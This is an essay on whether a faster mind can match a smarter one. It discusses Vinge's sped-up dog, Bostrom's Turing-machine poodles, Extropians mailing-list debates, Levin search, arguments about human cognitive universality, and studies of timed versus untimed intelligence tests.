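Chaser's three years of training are 0.3% of a thousand years. Hundreds of millions of dogs are alive today, and together they live through hundreds of thousands of dog-years every day. None is known to have learned chess or grammar. But each dog starts learning from the beginning, and very little of what it learns reaches the next. Their failures are therefore strong evidence of what a dog can do in its first dozen years, but almost no evidence of what it could do in its second century, when it could build on everything it learned in the first.

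A digital dog could in principle live for a thousand years, but its makers' choices would affect how much it learned. Ordinary dogs learn less well as they age, so the makers would have to stop the simulated brain from ageing. They would also have to decide whether to give it extra memory, company or a teacher. Some of these changes would come close to the clever rewiring that Vinge distinguished from speed.

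Even if the digital dog failed, its chance of success might have been small rather than zero. If it succeeded after lessons, the experimenters would have shown that a dog can learn the insight from someone who already has it. To answer Vinge's question, they would have to let the dog find the insight on its own.

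## Could dogs carry out a genius's thinking by following simple steps?

Dogs might produce a human insight without any dog having to find it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how in *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), which he posted on 5 October to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people enthusiastic about radical new technology. He was writing a paper on superintelligence, by which he meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He asked whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become superintelligent if someone sped it up enough, and argued half-jokingly that even dogs could perform at the level of a genius.

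### One machine that can do the work of all the others

Bostrom relied on a result from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a long tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At each step the machine reads one square and looks up in a fixed table of rules which symbol to write there, which direction to move and which internal state to enter next.

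Machines with different tables can do different jobs, such as adding numbers or sorting names. Turing proved that a single table is enough for every such job. If you write a description of another machine on the tape, followed by that machine's input, a machine with this table will follow the description and give the same output as the other machine. The description is a program, and a machine that can follow any such description is called a universal machine.

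The table of rules can be short. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin published a universal Turing machine with four internal states and six symbols, which needs at most 24 rules. A border collie that can learn 1,022 names could presumably learn 24 responses.

Bostrom observed that a person of normal intelligence could also do a universal machine's work by hand, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. He combined this with Church's thesis, the widely accepted claim that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically. If brains work mechanically, which Bostrom assumed and the physicist Roger Penrose disputes, a person with the right program could reproduce a genius's thinking step by step. This would take an absurdly long time at normal speed, but a large enough speed-up would make up for that.

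### The recipe

Bostrom's recipe calls for twenty poodles, nanotechnology and a "universal intelligence algorithm", meaning a program that would produce intelligence on any machine able to run it. It goes like this:

1. Trainers teach the poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine. Coloured lights give the input, and a dog answers by pushing with a paw. Bostrom thought poodles could learn this in a few months.
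2. Engineers upload the dogs' brains to a "Jupiter brain", an imagined computer the size of a planet.
3. The computer shows each virtual dog a virtual tape by stimulating its optic nerve, and takes the dog's answer from the activity in its motor nerves.
4. The dogs run back and forth along the tape and carry out simple instructions. The instructions are on one side of the tape, so the dogs don't have to remember them.
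5. All twenty dogs do every step, and the most common answer counts. Sooner or later a dog will get bored and make mistakes, but the others probably won't get bored at the same moment. A dog that disagrees with the majority gets a virtual electric shock.
6. The program on the tape is either the universal intelligence algorithm or a simulation of an uploaded human genius.

Whether this would work depends on how accurate and how fast the dogs are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Fast Thinking* (1987) reports an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Suppose, generously, that the dogs need only one step for each operation. If each dog gets one step in a hundred wrong, independently of the others, the chance that ten or more of the twenty get the same step wrong is about 1.7 × 10^-15. The vote would then fail once or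 twice in every second of the genius's thinking. If each dog gets only one step in a thousand wrong, the vote would fail about once in 170 years of that thinking. However, the dogs' mistakes may not be independent, because a signal that confuses one dog might well confuse them all.

Speed is a bigger problem. If each step took the dogs one second, they would need about 32 million years to produce one second of the genius's thinking. In Vinge's thousand years, they would produce about 32 millionths of a second. Dennett imagined two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower. Both compute the same function, he wrote, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. The dogs would need an enormous speed-up before anyone could have a conversation with the genius they were simulating.

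### Whose insight would it be?

Hal Finney (1997), a programmer, replied that this was not a very interesting answer. He argued that assuming a superintelligent program exists in effect assumes that superintelligence already exists, since an ordinary computer could run the program much better than a pack of dogs could. He thought the interesting question was how hard it would be to create the program. He also held that people or dogs who ran it would create a superintelligence without being one. He wanted to know what a person sped up a million times could do with their own reasoning, and he had once proposed giving an average person unlimited time on hard problems from Mensa tests.

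Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), who later became known for his writing on the dangers of AI, told Bostrom more bluntly that he was "entirely incorrect, for much the same reason as Searle". In his view, intelligence depends on the program, not on whether a human, a dog or a computer carries out the steps.

The philosopher John Searle published his Chinese Room argument in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* (2004) describes someone who knows only English, alone in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside receive sensible answers in Chinese and think a Chinese speaker is inside. Searle argued that the person in the room understands no Chinese, and that a computer following a program would understand none either. His critics gave the systems reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*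 describes as the view that the person is only one part of a larger system, and that the system as a whole might understand Chinese.

Searle answered that the person could memorise all the instructions, and so contain the whole system, yet still understand no Chinese. This version is relevant to Bostrom's argument about people because he guessed that a universal intelligence algorithm might be short enough to memorise. Defenders of the systems reply can say that a second mind would be running inside the first, but they don't need to claim that the original person has learned Chinese. For the same reason, you can disagree with Searle about computers and still think that the poodles learn nothing about the genius's ideas.

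The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg compared the dogs to nerve cells, which are not intelligent individually but make up a brain that is. Sandberg (1997) also distinguished "qualitative intelligence", the ability to come up with good solutions, from "quantitative intelligence", the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He said that speeding up a mind increases only its quantitative intelligence. His standard example was an uploaded dog, which would still be a dog after living for millennia.

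Bostrom's kennel supports Sandberg's distinction. If you replaced the poodles with office clerks or microchips, you would get the same genius, perhaps faster. The same poodles would sort names if you put a name-sorting program on the tape. The program therefore determines how good the answers can be, while the dogs affect how fast they arrive and how many mistakes they contain.

### A week's lessons and a very powerful computer

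The next day Bostrom (1997) conceded most of this. He agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent, called his first message "rather silly" and said he had posted it to start a discussion. He then made a more serious claim, which he labelled (H), about a person of normal intelligence who knows the basics of a programming language and has an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms. According to (H), someone could within a week teach this person enough to program the computer to become superintelligent.

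(H) is a better answer to Finney than the poodles were, because nobody has to supply a finished mind. Bostrom thought the program might be very simple, perhaps a learning rule that would fit on the back of an envelope. A clever person might find one in a few months or even an afternoon. He suggested nobody had done so because the program would be too inefficient to be practical.

Finney was not convinced. A year earlier, in *Infinitely fast computer*, Finney (1996) had asked the list how long a typical programmer with such a machine would take to write a superintelligent program. One member, William Kitchen, guessed weeks for an occasional programmer like himself and possibly hours for a first-class one. Felix Ungman (1996) responded by announcing a mock contest for the code, open to anyone. In 1997, Finney wrote that when he tried to think of a concrete plan, he found it hard to know where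 to start. He considered Tierra, a program by the biologist Thomas Ray in which small programs compete and reproduce. On a fast enough computer, it might evolve minds as intelligent as ours, but they could be so unlike us that the programmer would never notice them.

Bostrom saw a similar gap in his own proposal. He wrote that the programmer would need a formal test of intelligence, because judging every candidate by hand would take too long. A fixed IQ test would not work, since the computer would find a program that could answer only those questions. Sandberg said that recognising AI seems to require AI.

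### Trying every program

The mathematician Leonid Levin found a method in the early 1970s that does part of what (H) requires. It can solve a problem without any understanding of it, if someone supplies a way to check the answers. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of factoring, which means finding smaller numbers that multiply to give a larger one. You list all possible programs and spend half your computing time on the first, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on. Whenever a program produces an answer, you check it by division. Eventually a program that is good at factoring will have had enough time to finish.

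Suppose the best program for a task is ℓ bits long and takes a time T. Levin's search then finishes within about

2^ℓ × T

because a program of ℓ bits gets roughly a 1/2^ℓ share of the computing time. The multiplier depends on the length of the program and stays the same however large the problem is. In principle the poodles could run this search too. The search program itself is short, and nobody has to know the clever program in advance, so it avoids Finney's first objection wherever a checker exists.

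The search would take far too long in practice. A program of 100 bits is about as long as a dozen typed characters, and 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. If the program needs one second to solve the problem, the search could take 4 × 10^22 years. A computer a trillion times faster could still take 40 billion years, almost three times the age of the universe. As in any search with two options at each step, a millionfold speed-up adds only about 20 steps, which here means programs 20 bits, or two and a half characters, longer. Even the rule on Bostrom's envelope would probably be much longer than a dozen characters. Hutter, in *The fastest and shortest algorithm for all well-defined problems*, cut the multiplier to 5 by running only programs that come with a proof that they work and a limit on how long they take. But searching for proofs adds a fixed amount of time, which is also enormous.

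Knowledge can make this search practical where extra speed can't. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, build on an observation by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of this branch of theory. Experience lets a solver describe useful programs more briefly, for example by reusing parts that worked before, and every bit saved halves the search. Achille and Soatto show that the greatest possible speed-up from past data grows exponentially with the information that the data share with the solution. By this measure, 40 bits of relevant knowledge could shorten the search as much as a computer a trillion times faster. They also warn that a system with unlimited computing power and a reliable checker can become a savant, which finds answers by brute force and learns nothing it could use elsewhere. The poodles running Levin's search would be like this, able to factor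 a number but hardly showing insight.

The theorem also supports less of (H) than it might appear to, because anyone can check a factor by dividing, but Bostrom's programmer has no comparable test for intelligence.

### Evolution had no insight either

Evolution seems to have worked without a checker of that kind. Damien Sullivan (1997) told Bostrom that evolution, which tries many things, keeps what works best and repeats, was the simple algorithm he was looking for. Bostrom had himself suggested simulating evolution on the powerful computer. John Clark (1997) then relayed, third-hand, Eric Drexler's estimate that 10^38 machine instructions would be enough to simulate every brain that existed before humanity.

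Finney objected that brains evolve in response to the world around them, so the computer would have to simulate bodies and surroundings as well. He thought this could multiply the computation needed by 10,000 or 100,000. Bostrom replied that the rest of nature might take less computation to simulate than brains do, but he gave up the argument for another reason. He wrote that there may be around 10^18 habitable planets and we know of intelligent life on only one, so we can't tell how lucky our evolution was, and a simulation of the right length might produce only worms.

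Discussion on the list returned to the dog in September 1998, when Brent Allsop (1998) disputed Bostrom's (1998) claim that no amount of speed would turn a dog's brain into the equivalent of a human one. Allsop argued that the atoms and molecules on the early Earth were certainly less intelligent than a dog, yet had produced dogs and people because they were so numerous and had so much time. He counted a dog's DNA as part of its intelligence and concluded that dogs could eventually accomplish everything a human mind might.

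Allsop's example of evolution shows that a stupid process can produce something clever if it runs long enough, so Vinge can't be defended by claiming that this is impossible. Anyone who thinks the sped-up dog would fail needs a reason that applies to the dog but not to evolution.

Evolution changes animals' brains over generations because genes vary and some animals leave more offspring than others. The rule f that takes a mind from one state to the next therefore changes too. Allsop's argument is about what the descendants of dogs might become, whereas Vinge's dog is a single animal that keeps the same rule for a thousand years. Its DNA does not improve as it gets older, so counting the DNA as part of its intelligence doesn't help.

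Time alone is not enough, even if dogs can evolve over many generations. The dog and human lines have been evolving for equally long since they separated, and only the human line developed algebra. A breeder who selected dogs for problem-solving might get further, and at one generation every two years would have 500 generations in a thousand years. But the breeder would be deciding which dogs did well, which is the checker's job in Levin's search.

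A single brain arguably contains a kind of evolution, since a dog tries things and repeats what works. Sullivan thought of intelligence in roughly this way, but he expected that a dog would never discover general relativity because its hardware limits it. A dog's trial and error can select only among ideas the dog is able to have, and nobody knows where that limit lies.

Earlier in 1998 another member of the list had said that a dog running a million times faster is still a dog. Eugene Leitl (1998) agreed, but added that superintelligence might emerge almost at once if there were an evolutionary path to it and enough computing power to follow that path. His condition also applies to the poodles. Speed can make up for lower-quality thinking only if something else provides the right program or a way to change the design, and Vinge gave his dog neither. A sped-up person might be able to write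 the program.

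## Does what is true of a dog carry over to a sped-up human?

Suppose Vinge's dog would fail however long it lived. That alone tells us nothing about people. To get from the dog to a sped-up human, Vinge needed a further premise, the second line here:

1. Some human thoughts are beyond a dog at any speed.
2. Some possible minds stand to people as people stand to dogs.
3. So some of those minds' thoughts are beyond a person at any speed.

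If the second line is true, the conclusion follows almost immediately, and the dog only illustrates it. The dog example would show that one mind can be permanently cut off from another's thoughts, but not that this ever happens to people.

### The case for minds above ours

Bostrom (1998) borrowed Vinge's terms "weak" and "strong" in *FAQ*, a set of answers about superintelligence that he posted to the Extropians list on 4 August. He wrote that speed would never make a dog's brain the equivalent of a human one. He drew the parallel with humans more cautiously, writing that "some people think" there could be a superintelligence that no human brain could match at any speed, without saying whether he agreed. He added that the distinction between weak and strong might not be at all clear-cut.

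He explained his doubt six weeks later. In *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, Bailey (1998), another member of the list, had asked whether a superintelligence would make discoveries people never could, or only make the same ones sooner. Bailey imagined shutting one in a room in 1600 with all the physics of the day. It would probably arrive at general relativity before 1915, but people got there too. Bailey could not think of anything that only a superintelligence could discover, but he saw that this proved little, since people could not identify a feat entirely beyond their minds.

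Bostrom repeated his point from the year before that people could in principle simulate a superintelligence step by step. In practice, he thought, its processing power might be so superior that "qualitatively superior" would be the least misleading way to describe it. He added that a gifted Roman child brought up today could do what we do, but that no amount of education would make us the equals of a superintelligence. The Roman child is a fair example of what education can do, but the claim about us assumes the point in dispute.

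Bostrom was less hesitant in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a quality superintelligence as a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter in quality. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, such a mind could do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it were no better or faster at the things people can do. Bostrom argued for the possibility by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. One example was congenital amusia, a condition in which people can't recognise or hum simple tunes although their minds are normal in most other ways. He inferred that such talents need specialised brain circuits as well as general intelligence, so there could be useful talents that no human has, and we might never notice their absence.

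Amusia is in one way better evidence than the dog, because it shows a gap between people who are otherwise alike. But someone with amusia may still have a slower way of composing, even though they lack the usual one. They can read a score, study harmony and measure pitch with a machine, and in a thousand years they could probably learn to write a competent fugue without ever hearing the tune in it.

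Bostrom allowed for this by distinguishing a mind's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do by first creating another kind of mind. He held that a faster mind and a better one have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the other. Even on his account, then, a sped-up human could get past human limits by building a better mind, which a sped-up dog presumably could not do.

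In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), Yudkowsky tried to say what makes one mind better than another. He quoted the essay on the Extropians list that December, defining "smartness" by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. All four depend on the mind's "semantic primitives", the concepts it treats as simple, and on how it can combine and manipulate them.

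He compared the gap between comprehending and inventing to the gap between NP and P in complexity theory. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time, and NP is the class whose answers it can check in a reasonable time. For example, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, though nobody has proved it.

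Yudkowsky then imagined a mind that would find everything people can comprehend obvious in retrospect, and everything they can invent simply obvious. It would take in all human knowledge at once, as we take in a picture. Minds like this could form basic concepts that our brains "could only simulate through billions of years of labor". He admitted that he had thought of this kind of advance in about thirty seconds.

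Someone on the list objected that smartness is a cluster of separate skills. Yudkowsky answered that his scheme allowed for this, and described himself as good at tracing single causal links but unable to form long chains of them. The objection still weakens the premise about minds above ours. If mental abilities are separate, minds can't be ranked on a single scale, and "as people stand to dogs" has no single meaning. Dogs, for example, are far better than we are at telling smells apart. A machine might surpass us in many such ways and still have no thoughts that we couldn't come to understand.

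### The case for a single threshold

On the opposing view, people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and minds past it differ only in speed and memory. If this is right, no mind surpasses us in the way that we surpass dogs.

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, gave a full version of this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He called people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He argued that systems often improve gradually and then jump to universality. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, but with ten digits whose value depends on their position, you can write any whole number. A better notation could make numbers shorter to write, but it couldn't express any new ones. Deutsch thought that the human ability to create explanations was a jump of this kind, and that people could use computers when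 their brains were too slow or had too little memory for an explanation. He compared believing in truths that other minds could grasp and we could not, even with such help, to believing in the supernatural.

The science fiction writer Greg Egan took a similar view in an interview with the philosopher Russell Blackford (*Interview with Greg Egan*, 2009). Egan said that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga home computer could do any calculation his 2008 iMac could, except those that involve responding to outside events in real time. He suspected that "something broadly similar" holds for minds that have mastered abstract reasoning. He believed that billion-year-old aliens would know a great deal that we don't, but that we could understand it with enough patience and "a very large notebook".

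The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, likewise thought that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important, though he admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him. Later that year he criticised Vinge's suggestion that post-humans would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us because it seems unable to think abstractly at all, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a mind that can think abstractly could understand one that does so better. Vinge replied that he had no killer argument against this, but that he still had the opposite intuition.

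Damien Sullivan took a helpful comparison from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In BlooP, a simple programming language Hofstadter described, a program must set the maximum number of times a loop can repeat before starting it. A second language, FlooP, has no such requirement, so its programs can compute some functions, such as the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function, that no BlooP program can compute for every input. A faster computer would not help, because BlooP lacks a kind of instruction, much as Vinge thought that extra speed would not give a dog the abilities it lacks.

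But FlooP is already universal. If Church's thesis is right, the more powerful language that Hofstadter called GlooP can't exist. In 1996, Sullivan compared Yudkowsky to BlooP admiring the difference between itself and FlooP, and warned that the rise in ability might "plateau at some universal point".

In that case, the step from BlooP to FlooP is real, but there is no further step after it. BlooP has endless grades of its own, all below FlooP, because each extra level of nested loops lets its programs compute new functions. So the many steps among animals, from worms to fish to dogs, are not evidence of another step above humans.

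Bostrom's book argues against treating human intelligence as the upper limit. He wrote that we are probably the stupidest possible biological species that could start a technological civilisation, and that we fill that role because we got there first. It would be a strange coincidence if the least intelligence needed for farming and writing were also the most that any mind could have. Deutsch's discussion of numerals suggests a reply. The first notation to use place value could already represent every whole number, however clumsy its inventors were. If understanding works like that, the first species to cross the threshold gains the full capacity to understand, and there is no coincidence to explain. We have seen only one species cross such a threshold, which is consistent with both accounts.

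### Hall on individuals and communities

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, used "universality" in a different sense. He asked whether there is a level of ability at which a learning machine can improve itself without limit, and whether people have reached it. He tried to keep this question separate from speed, but found it hard not to think of a fast enough machine as strictly more powerful than a person. An AI a thousand times faster than us could produce a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

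Hall began with the case against universality, which includes an argument much like the one about the dog. He wrote that chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it, because there is a clear limit to the concepts they can form. He noted that a similar argument can be made about people, who learn quickly in childhood, then settle into a stable understanding of the world, and have never shown runaway self-improvement.

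On the other side, Hall pointed out how much the human record differs from that of our nearest relatives. Chimpanzees have almost the same genes as people, but only about 100,000 of them were left, while humans had spread everywhere. Neanderthals, by his account, had kept essentially the same technology for 100,000 years. Hall thought a difference this large needed a qualitative explanation, such as a general learning ability. Both sides accept that something important changed, but a species with language and culture could take over the planet even if there were many truths it could never understand.

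He also observed that many people feel no fixed limit to what they could learn, and wrote that we feel like "slow Turing machines with short tapes". For example, we can't visualise four-dimensional objects, but we can represent them in other ways and predict their properties, and this gets easier with practice. This is good evidence that people can work around a missing ability. But as Hall recognised, feeling no limit is poor evidence that there isn't one, because we might not notice what we can't think; a dog presumably feels no limit either.

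Hall found his argument from science the most convincing. The scientific community has no apparent upper bound on what it can learn, and he thought that anyone who could build a human-level AI could build a community of them. This only partly supports the case for a lone sped-up human, since Hall thought the average individual might fall just below universality. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done" while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. His evidence for a line near 140 was thin: a website's figure for research scientists and the rough share of people who become scientists or engineers.

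He also worried that a single person with no limit on lifespan might become too set in their ways to learn anything really new. A community can overcome this because different people bring different assumptions, and some of those assumptions turn out to be right. If Hall is correct, a sped-up university might go on learning after a sped-up professor had stopped. He still ended optimistically, writing that if human intelligence is universal, machines may be faster and have more capacity, but they will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

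### What universality leaves open

The threshold view gets much of its appeal from Turing's result about universal machines, but Turing's proof concerns carrying out instructions, which Bostrom's poodles could in principle do too. Deutsch and Egan must therefore mean a more demanding threshold, such as the ability to create and understand explanations. Nobody has proved that this ability is all or nothing, and Egan said only that he suspected it.

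Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural is also too hasty. An explanation could follow from ordinary physics and still be too large for any human brain to take in. He could answer that a computer would hold the parts that don't fit. But then, as in the systems reply to Searle, the understanding may belong only to the person and the computer together.

Readers of Blackford's post raised more practical doubts. One wrote that understanding a complex relationship requires enough working memory to model all its parts at once. Another pointed out that the chess program Rybka was rated about 400 points higher than Chessmaster on the same hardware. Under the standard rating formula, a player with that lead scores about 91% of the points. Both programs run on universal machines of equal speed, so the difference lies in how well each uses its time. Chessmaster might catch up with enough time for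 each move, which is roughly what Egan would expect of minds.

Vinge gave the dog only a thousand years, so how long a mind needs matters a great deal. A person simulating another mind by hand would be about as slow as the poodles, which needed 32 million years for each second of thought. Even sped up a million times, the person would need 32 years of outside time for each second. Yudkowsky had this kind of delay in mind when he called Turing-equivalence "practically irrelevant". Sullivan partly agreed, but thought that treating people as universal machines with self-awareness removed the philosophical point of the Singularity, "although not entirely the practical" one.

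### A proof nobody can hold in mind at once

A long proof shows how two universal minds could still differ in quality. In the second half of the twentieth century, about a hundred mathematicians worked out a complete list of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a broad class of symmetries. Their proof fills more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of papers.

At a page a day, a suitably trained person could study a 10,000-page proof in about 27 years, and could go through it 36 times in a thousand years. They could check every step, keep the results in a notebook, and so know that the theorem was true. But psychologists often put working memory at about four separate items, so this person would only ever have a tiny part of the argument in mind at once.

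This might matter if they wanted to find something new. Suppose the proof contains 1,000 separate results, and anyone who noticed how a particular ten of them fit together would see a much shorter proof. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten. Checking them all at one per second would take about 8 × 10^15 subjective years. Even with a speed-up factor of one million, that is about 8 billion years in the outside world.

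A mind that could consider all 1,000 results at once might recognize the right ten without searching. Once it had written down the short proof, the sped-up person could perhaps follow it in an afternoon. Both minds are universal, and each could eventually reach any thought the other has, but only the first would find the proof in a reasonable time. In Yudkowsky's terms, the person can comprehend the proof but can't invent it.

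Mathematicians don't search blindly. They learn to treat a group of results as a single idea, so four items in working memory can hold a great deal, and someone with a thousand years to practise might become extraordinarily good at this. More room in working memory would not be enough by itself. A mind with 1,000 results in view faces the same number of combinations, so it would also need a way to tell which are promising. No one has shown that a mind could do this for problems that defeat a well-trained human with unlimited patience.

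In the 1998 discussion, Vinge described a mind that fits this example quite well. Its decision-making part might be no deeper than a human's, but it would draw on a far richer set of lower-level processes than ours. From outside, it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Such a mind could explain its conclusions to us, at least one at a time, and still be better than us in a way that we could not match by thinking faster.

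### What insects know about people

We might still understand something about some minds even if they are as far beyond us as we are beyond much simpler animals. In July 1998, Finney discussed the popular analogy that a post-human would be to a human as a human is to an insect. He argued that insects don't understand people in our sense, so the fair question is whether the models of the world that evolution has built into them work on people.

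Insects can predict human behavior well enough for some purposes. A butterfly flies away from large animals, including people trying to catch it, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived alongside us. These insects predict almost nothing we do, but they get right what matters to their survival often enough to persist. Finney concluded that we might likewise infer some simple things about how post-humans would behave, without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

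This is a useful correction to the idea that a big enough gap makes the stronger mind completely unpredictable, but it is less reassuring about living alongside one. Over countless generations, insects that misjudged large animals died, and people would have no such history with minds stronger than their own. The insects' success also stops where people do something no ordinary large animal does, such as spraying a pesticide, and a butterfly that thought faster would be no better prepared for that.

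## Can people or AI models make up for lower ability with more time?

In a debate in June 1996, Finney argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought. This is a bolder claim than Vinge's about minds above ours, because it puts a limit inside the human range. It is also easier to test, because researchers can give average people problems that usually only very able people solve, whereas no superintelligence is available to study.

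He proposed testing whether "an average guy" with unlimited time could solve hard problems set by Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on IQ tests. He worried that cheating might be hard to prevent.

Nobody appears to have run this test as he described it, and either result would leave questions open. If the average person succeeded, time would have made up for some ability, but solving a puzzle that someone has already solved is very different from discovering general relativity. If the person failed after a month, they might still have had a small chance of success. The person would also have to commit to one answer without feedback. Otherwise, anyone could solve a puzzle with eight possible answers by guessing at most eight times.

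### What a faster clock does to an IQ score

Walsh claimed that speed alone does not make anything more intelligent. Yampolskiy replied that most IQ tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher on our current measures of intelligence.

Someone who thinks k times faster and has T minutes to take a test should score the same as they would at ordinary speed with kT minutes. If k is large enough, they score what they would with no time limit, so the gap between their timed and untimed scores is the most that speed could add.

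*Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) measured this gap with Raven's matrices, a widely used reasoning test. Each problem shows a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker chooses the missing figure from eight options. Gonthier randomly assigned 295 French undergraduates to take 18 of the problems with no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit.

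| Time limit | Students | Average time used | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 11.9 minutes | 10.47 |
| 20 minutes | 99 | 10.1 minutes | 9.22 |
| 10 minutes | 99 | 8.0 minutes | 8.52 |

The students with no time limit scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than those with ten minutes, and 0.35 higher than those with twenty. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On the usual IQ scale it is 15 points, so the larger gap equals about nine IQ points. An average student with no time limit would have outscored roughly 73% of the ten-minute group.

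Yampolskiy is therefore right that speed would raise the score, but only up to a point. The slowest student in the untimed group took just over 30 minutes. If the students in that group had thought a little over three times as fast, they could all have finished in ten minutes without rushing. Thinking a million times as fast would not have raised their scores further.

Not all of the nine points came from having more time to think. A clock on the screen also seems to change how people work, even when they have all the time they need. Students in the ten-minute group ran out of time on only about 2% of the problems and had a fifth of their time left on average. The twenty-minute group left about half of their time unused and still did worse than the students with no limit. They hurried from the start, spending 21 seconds on the first problem, compared with 30 for the untimed students. They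 were also less accurate than untimed students who took equally long over a problem. Gonthier thought they probably checked less and settled for answers they were less sure of.

The untimed students could have kept going much longer, but they stopped after 12 minutes on average, with only about a third of the last six problems right. They spent an average of 73 seconds on the second-to-last problem and just 45 on the last, apparently because some had given up. Finney's test would need more stubborn people, like the few Gonthier has come across who spent more than an hour trying to solve every problem in the full test.

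### Who gains from extra time?

Extra time can help a weaker solver catch up with a stronger one who is in a hurry. If both have plenty of time, the weaker solver catches up only if the extra time helps them more. Gonthier found no sign that it does. The gap between a student two standard deviations above average and one equally far below was nearly 13 points with a ten-minute limit and nearly 14 with no limit. Removing the limit raised the average score by only about two points.

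The stronger students were also slower. With no time limit, a student two standard deviations above average would spend about 26 seconds longer on each problem than a student two standard deviations below. Most of the extra time went to hard problems. Strong students may have used the time better, or they may have kept going because they could tell they were making progress.

A study of the SAT, the American college admissions test, found similar results on a larger scale. For *Effect of Fewer Questions Per Section on SAT I Scores*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2003) put shortened sections into two national sittings of the test. Some students had to answer 23 verbal questions rather than 35 in the same 30 minutes, which raised the time per question from about 51 seconds to 78. According to ETS, which ran the research, giving students one and a half times the usual time per question produced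 only modest gains.

Extra time on the SAT raised math scores most for students who were already good at math. The Harvard Crimson's *College Board Frustrated By Court Settlement Mandating SAT Studies* quotes Wayne Camara of the College Board, which owns the SAT, as saying that students scoring in the 400s and low 500s got no benefit from extra time, while those above 600 would gain about 30 points on the 200-to-800 scale. Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT* describes an analysis by Howard Wainer and colleagues, including Bridgeman and Trapani, which also found that more able students improved more. These reports come from closely related research, so they are weaker evidence than independent findings would be.

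A likely explanation is that a student who knows how to solve a quadratic equation can use an extra 30 seconds to finish or check it, while the extra time doesn't help a student who has never learned the method. Given a year and a textbook, the second student might gain more than the first.

Some evidence points the other way. *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues, 2014) analysed how long 1,020 German adults spent on computer-based tasks. In problem solving, people who spent longer on a task were more likely to succeed, especially on harder tasks. This link was stronger for less skilled people. In reading, which is more routine, people who took longer did worse, especially on easier tasks.

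Less skilled people may therefore be able to partly compensate by working slowly and carefully. But these adults chose how long to spend, and someone who is close to a solution has a good reason to continue. Spending longer could therefore be linked to success even if forcing people to spend longer would not help them. The experiments with Raven's matrices and the SAT are better evidence of the effect of extra time, because the experimenters set the time limits.

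### Why faster people tend to score higher

Many psychologists have suspected that intelligence depends on mental speed. They usually measure speed with tasks so easy that almost everyone gets them right, such as pressing the key that matches the position of a light. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found that people with higher intelligence test scores tended to be faster. The average correlation was −0.24 (Schubert, 2016, *The relationship between mental speed and mental abilities*), which is negative because shorter reaction times go with higher scores.

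Given a correlation of this size, we would expect someone who is already one standard deviation faster than average to score about 3.6 IQ points above average. We can't infer from this what effect speeding up a slow person would have.

For example, suppose that some property of the brain, such as how well its parts are connected, correlates at 0.5 with speed and at 0.5 with test scores. If nothing else links the two, speed and scores will correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, almost exactly what the review found. But making someone faster without changing that property would not change their score. Sheppard and Vernon also reported that shared genetic factors account for much of the link between speed and IQ, which is consistent with both this explanation and a direct effect of speed.

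Time limits could also produce part of the correlation, since fast people finish more questions. The evidence is mixed. In 2002 Oliver Wilhelm and Ralf Schulze gave 367 people both timed and untimed reasoning tests, and speed correlated more strongly with the timed scores. An earlier study found no significant difference, according to *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (2023). The 2023 study tested 200 people and found a correlation of −0.42 between reaction times and reasoning, which weakened slightly after the researchers statistically removed the effect of the time limit.

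It also split response time into two parts. Basic response time, which is the same however many keys there are to choose from, correlated with performance on the timed test but not with reasoning. Only the extra time people needed as the number of choices grew correlated with reasoning. Speeding up all of a person's thinking would shorten both. Reasoning seems to depend on how well people cope with added complexity, which may vary for reasons other than the speed of their nerve cells.

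Mashburn et al. (2023) argue that attention explains differences in intelligence better than speed does. If they are right, speeding someone up would leave them as easily distracted as before, because their mind would still wander just as many times per thousand thoughts.

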